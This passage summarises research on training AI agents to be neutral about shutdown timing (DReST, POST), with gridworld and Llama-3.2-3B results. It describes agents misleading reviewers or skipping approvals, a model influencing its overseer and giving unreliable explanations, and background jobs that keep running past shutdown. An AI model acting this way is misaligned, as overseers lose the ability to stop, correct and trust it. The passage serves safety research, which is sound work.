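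The DReST agents scored 0.995 on neutrality and 0.900 on usefulness, while the default agents scored 0.199 and 0.936. Both kinds took about as long to learn to collect coins. DReST agents also became almost fully neutral in eight other gridworlds. In one of these, neither kind learned to reach the best coin, which was far from the start. The DReST agents still chose evenly between lengths, so an agent can learn neutrality without becoming good at its task.

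Each of these agents trained in a single gridworld. Cullen and colleagues tested whether the behaviour carries over to new ones. They trained neural networks with PPO and A2C on 976 gridworlds, many of them rotated, reflected or shifted versions of the same designs. The 200 test gridworlds came from designs the agents had never seen. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, the language model from the overseer test, with a method related to GRPO. The results are averages over five training runs.

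| Agent | Usefulness in training | Usefulness in testing | Neutrality in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, default | Not reported | 1.000 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DReST | Not reported | 1.000 | 0.966 |

In new gridworlds, DReST agents were 11% (PPO) and 17% (A2C) more useful than default agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing trajectory lengths at random kept the agents from memorising the training gridworlds. The gains could also arise because usefulness depends on the chosen length. If the best coins are easier to reach in short trajectories, an agent that often chooses short trajectories will score higher. More tuning could also explain the PPO gain, since the researchers tried 48 combinations of training settings with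 DReST but only 18 with the default reward.

Agents were much more neutral in testing when they had trained on a wider variety of gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues trained PPO agents for 20 million steps. Neutrality was 0.524 for agents trained on only the 34 original designs, with no altered versions, and 0.805 for agents trained on all 976 gridworlds.

The language model's test was easier because its 1,000 tasks had the same form as its training tasks, with higher coin values. The DReST model always took the best coin available for the trajectory length it chose, picking the long trajectory 436 times and the short one 564 times. It took longer than the default model to become fully useful.

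The model gave unreliable reasons for its choices. In one answer, it left the button alone and said that pressing it would bring no immediate advantage in collecting coins, even though the more valuable coin was out of reach otherwise. A person who read these explanations wouldn't learn that the model had been trained to choose at random.

### The cost in usefulness

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that neutral agents can give up any amount of useful work. Suppose the short trajectory earns 1 coin and the long one earns 100. A fully neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while a default agent earns 100. The usefulness score doesn't show this loss because it measures performance separately for each length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They chose their measure because an agent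 that always takes the longer trajectory violates POST.

A partly neutral agent would give up less reward than a fully neutral one. Thornley and colleagues trained agents without dividing by m, in a gridworld with one coin worth 1 and another worth between 0.01 and 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. An agent with a neutrality of 0.5 chooses one of the two lengths about 89% of the time. If it chose the long trajectory that often, with 10 coins there and 1 in the short one, it would average about 9 coins.

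Thornley and colleagues argue that partial neutrality would still be safe, because an agent that freely leaves a choice to a biased coin would have no reason to give anything up to bias the coin further.

They also expect the loss to be smaller outside training, where an agent can't just choose how long it runs. A neutral agent treats the chance of shutdown at each moment as fixed and works as well as it can given that chance, much as a person might if nothing they did could affect when they died. It can still prefer to finish its tasks sooner. It wouldn't try to get more time for a worthwhile repair, but the developer could extend the limit. It also wouldn't try to prevent a crash that would shut it down, so developers might have to reward that separately.

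*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that this drawback may be unnecessary. An agent could prefer to continue when nobody objects and prefer to stop once someone asks, especially if it takes the request as evidence that continuing would do harm. But the agent would have to care about what people want or about the harm, and outcome reward with a fixed scoring program doesn't teach that, as the off-switch game showed. Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a backup safeguard in case an agent's goals turn out to be wrong.

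### Pauses, refused approvals and work that continues

Neutrality concerns when shutdown happens, and many stops don't change the timing. Suppose the shop agent will shut down after 30 minutes whether a reviewer approves or refuses its database change. Both trajectories have the same length, so a POST agent can prefer the one in which the change is approved. It may then mislead the reviewer or skip the approval check, as an agent trained on ordinary outcome reward may.

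The same is true of a message that changes the task. If the clock keeps running during a pause, the agent gets less done in a trajectory of the same length, so it has a reason to avoid the pause. The agent loses nothing if the clock stops too.

Developers could try to extend the idea by training agents to have no preference between approved and refused requests, but those agents would also have no reason to explain their requests well. Compensation suits these cases better because it can make up for the reward lost through a refusal, although it also depends on a good estimate.

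A neutral agent may also arrange for its work to continue without it. Suppose the developers test the repair an hour after the agent shuts down. A background job that finishes the repair during that hour raises the agent's score whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent has an incentive to start one. The person can then shut down the agent without stopping the work they wanted to stop. To prevent this, developers could score the files as they were at shutdown.

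### Whether neutrality holds outside training

The training tasks in both sets of experiments were deterministic, so the agent knew exactly when shutdown would come if it pressed the button and when it would come if it didn't. The argument that neutral agents don't resist shutdown concerns situations where the timing is uncertain, so it relies on the agent generalizing from choices with known shutdown times to choices with uncertain ones.

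Cullen and colleagues' overseer test gives little support for this step. A neutral agent should never have influenced the overseer, but the DReST model did so in 47% of cases. That rate is consistent with a model that has only learned to choose at random whenever a question mentions shutdown. A small model may also lack the competence the argument assumes.

Thornley and colleagues give two reasons to expect neutrality to generalise better than most goals. Trainers can easily observe when a trajectory ends, so they are unlikely to reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, and neutrality is simpler to learn than everything people want from an agent. Both reasons are plausible, but gridworlds with at most 25 cells are a weak test of them.

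The argument also doesn't rule out resistance that uses no resources. Suppose running the tests as a background job, which the stop key can't end, takes no longer than running them in the terminal. A neutral agent then has no reason to prefer or avoid the background job. Thornley and colleagues think such cases are rare, because resistance nearly always uses some resources. In software, though, a single character at the end of a command may be the only difference between a job that a person can stop and one that they can't.
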